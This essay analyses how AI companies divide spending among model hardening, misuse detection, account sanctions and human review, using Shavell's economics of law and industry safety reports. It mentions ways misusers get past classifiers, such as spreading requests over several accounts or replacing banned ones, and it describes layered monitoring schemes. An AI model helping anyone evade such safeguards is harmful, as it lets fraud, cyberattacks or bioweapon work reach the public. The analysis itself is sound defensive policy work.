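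If the first ban stops an attacker for good, hardening and detection are nearly interchangeable. In the earlier race between success and detection, an attacker with a 1% chance of success and a 2% chance of detection per attempt succeeded about 33% of the time. Halving the per-attempt chance of success lowers this to 20%, and doubling the chance of detection lowers it to 19%, so the company can choose whichever is cheaper. But if the attacker can replace a banned account in minutes, better detection achieves much less, and the money should go to hardening or to making accounts harder to replace.

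### When sanctions fail

Shavell's *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003) considers when the law should prevent an act and when it should punish it. Prevention is attractive when offenders are hard to identify, when no feasible penalty is large enough, or when it is cheap. For example, it would be hard to catch people polluting a reservoir, and a fence may cost much less than stationing police around it. By contrast, society could prevent bad driving by putting a police officer in every car, but penalties are far cheaper.

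AI changes that last comparison because a classifier can monitor every conversation cheaply. Most of the burden falls on the people it wrongly blocks.

When a first offence could be catastrophic, punishment comes too late and nobody could pay for the damage. Shavell proposes penalising the dangerous act whether or not it causes harm. In one of his examples, an act is worth 50 to the person who commits it and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty that applies only when harm occurs has to be at least 500 to deter that person, who may not have 500. If the penalty for the act itself is certain, 50 is enough. AI companies do something similar when they ban or report people for trying to get dangerous help.

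However, the company has to recognise dangerous attempts. Shavell argues that the less the authorities know about an act's dangers compared with the person committing it, the stronger the case for waiting to see whether it causes harm. AI companies usually know little about their users' intentions, but they can't hold off acting until someone releases a virus. The practical solution is to refuse a whole class of requests and make exceptions for people with credentials.

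Sanctions do little against people who don't fear them or users the company can't trace, such as a reseller's customers. Effort aimed at those groups should therefore go mainly to hardening.

### How companies weigh the layers

Published guidance recommends using several layers but doesn't say how to divide a budget between them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that current techniques have flaws, and that layering them can give much stronger protection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the weaknesses of each layer. It notes, for example, that attackers can get past classifiers by spreading requests over several accounts and that human reviewers are slow, but it "does not prescribe an ideal combination of techniques".

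Companies adjust their safeguards to what a model can do and how much harm it could cause. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, a safety report on three models released in July 2026, describes safeguards adapted to each model's abilities. In an extreme example, Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions when it launched Fable 5.

The Frontier Model Forum found that company frameworks mostly define dangerous cyber abilities by how much they would help unskilled attackers. The frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-funded groups, although these may be able to do the most harm. A company that followed its framework too closely could therefore put too little effort into investigating them.

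### When a human review pays for itself

The right division also depends on the type of harm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, suggests that society should control the risks of typical private injuries mainly through lawsuits, but directly regulate activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. By the same logic, an AI company can rely more on sanctions for fraud than for biological weapons.

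The share of flags that must be correct to justify human review depends on how much harm each correct flag lets the company prevent. If a ten-minute review costs $5 and each correct flag lets the company prevent harm worth H dollars, reviewing flags is worth the cost as long as more than one in H/5 is correct.

| Type of misuse | Harm prevented per correct flag | Share of flags that must be correct |
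|---|---|---|
| Casual abuse | $1 | Review never pays |
| Fraud | $500 | 1 in 100 |
| Cyberattack | $1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Biological weapon | $5 million | 1 in a million |

The figure for cyberattacks comes from Redwood Research's rough estimate of $100 million in damage from 100,000 harmful queries, or $1,000 per query. The other figures are invented, and the one for biology assumes that 200 requests add one percentage point to the chance of an attack costing $100 billion. The calculations leave out the harm to innocent users when strangers read their conversations or reviewers wrongly close their accounts, so the real thresholds should be somewhat stricter.

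Redwood proposes a similar difference in effort. Experts would read perhaps the most suspicious 1% of exchanges on the specialist biology service, but only 0.01% of those on the main model. To keep costs down, weak, cheap monitors would check every exchange on the main model, and more expensive ones would check a random sample plus whatever the cheap ones flagged.

### Casual abuse and fraud

Casual abuse rarely justifies more than a refusal and an automatic warning, which cost almost nothing per request. Once a company has those, it probably does more good by spending its next dollar on reducing false positives. But some casual users cause serious harm. Someone who makes a sexual image of a classmate as a joke harms a real person, and a company should treat that much more like a crime than like a request for a gory scene.

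Fraud is harder to stop by refusing requests, because a scam message can look like an ordinary sales email. Anthropic leaves fraud and scams out of its cyber classifiers unless they involve malware or something similar, although it has separate classifiers for some related activities. The scale of an operation is often a better clue than the content of its messages. Meta's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum summarises it, sets a threshold for widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. To find operations of that size, a company needs investigators who can link accounts.

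Cybercrime research from before the chatbot era also favours pursuing the criminals. Schneier (2019), in *The Cost of Cybercrime*, quotes a study that estimated yearly costs for a typical citizen. Payment fraud cost tens of dollars and newer computer crimes only tens of cents, but defending against the infrastructure behind them cost tens of dollars. The study recommended spending less on precautions such as antivirus software and more on responding to crimes. According to the University of Cambridge, Ross Anderson, who worked on an earlier version of the study, said that a few gangs were behind many incidents, so locking them up would be far more effective.

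This supports giving police good evidence about the largest fraud operations, but it isn't a reason for an AI company to cut its safeguards. The study compared policing with products that millions of people have to buy separately, whereas one classifier covers all of a model's users. Criminal markets can also recover quickly from arrests, as the market for denial-of-service attacks did.

### Cyberattacks

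For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to work out which steps attackers find hardest and concentrate on stopping the model from helping with those. Blocking help with a newly discovered flaw, for example, may stop the whole attack. Companies can deal with easier steps by monitoring each account's whole pattern of use, since blocking a step that any scanner can do mostly annoys defenders.

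The balance between hardening and sanctions will shift as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra could identify vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but couldn't attack well-defended targets from start to finish on their own. Someone misusing a model like that has to fill in the missing steps and keep coming back for help, which gives the company many chances to notice. A model that could complete an attack after one instruction would give the company fewer chances. The company could still monitor the model's actions, but would have to be fast enough to interrupt them.

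Sometimes the money is best spent on finding and fixing flaws in important software, rather than on model hardening or sanctions. Clymer and colleagues note that this lowers the chance that an attack succeeds, or the damage if it does. In their formula, it reduces the risk from every attempt, including those by people who use no AI.

### Biological weapons

The risk of biological misuse justifies heavy spending on every layer of defense, starting with hardening, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic. But once a classifier blocks nearly all attacks, making it stricter adds little protection and blocks a lot of legitimate research. Additional money is then probably better spent on vetting users. Anthropic has introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to its models with more permissive biology safeguards. As more people get this access,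 the company has to put more effort into checking institutions and watching for misuse by approved users.

Redwood Research considers it possible but unlikely that one to 30 very good answers would be enough to help an attacker greatly. Detection would be less reliable in that case. The fewer answers a weapon requires, the more the company has to depend on the model refusing to give them.
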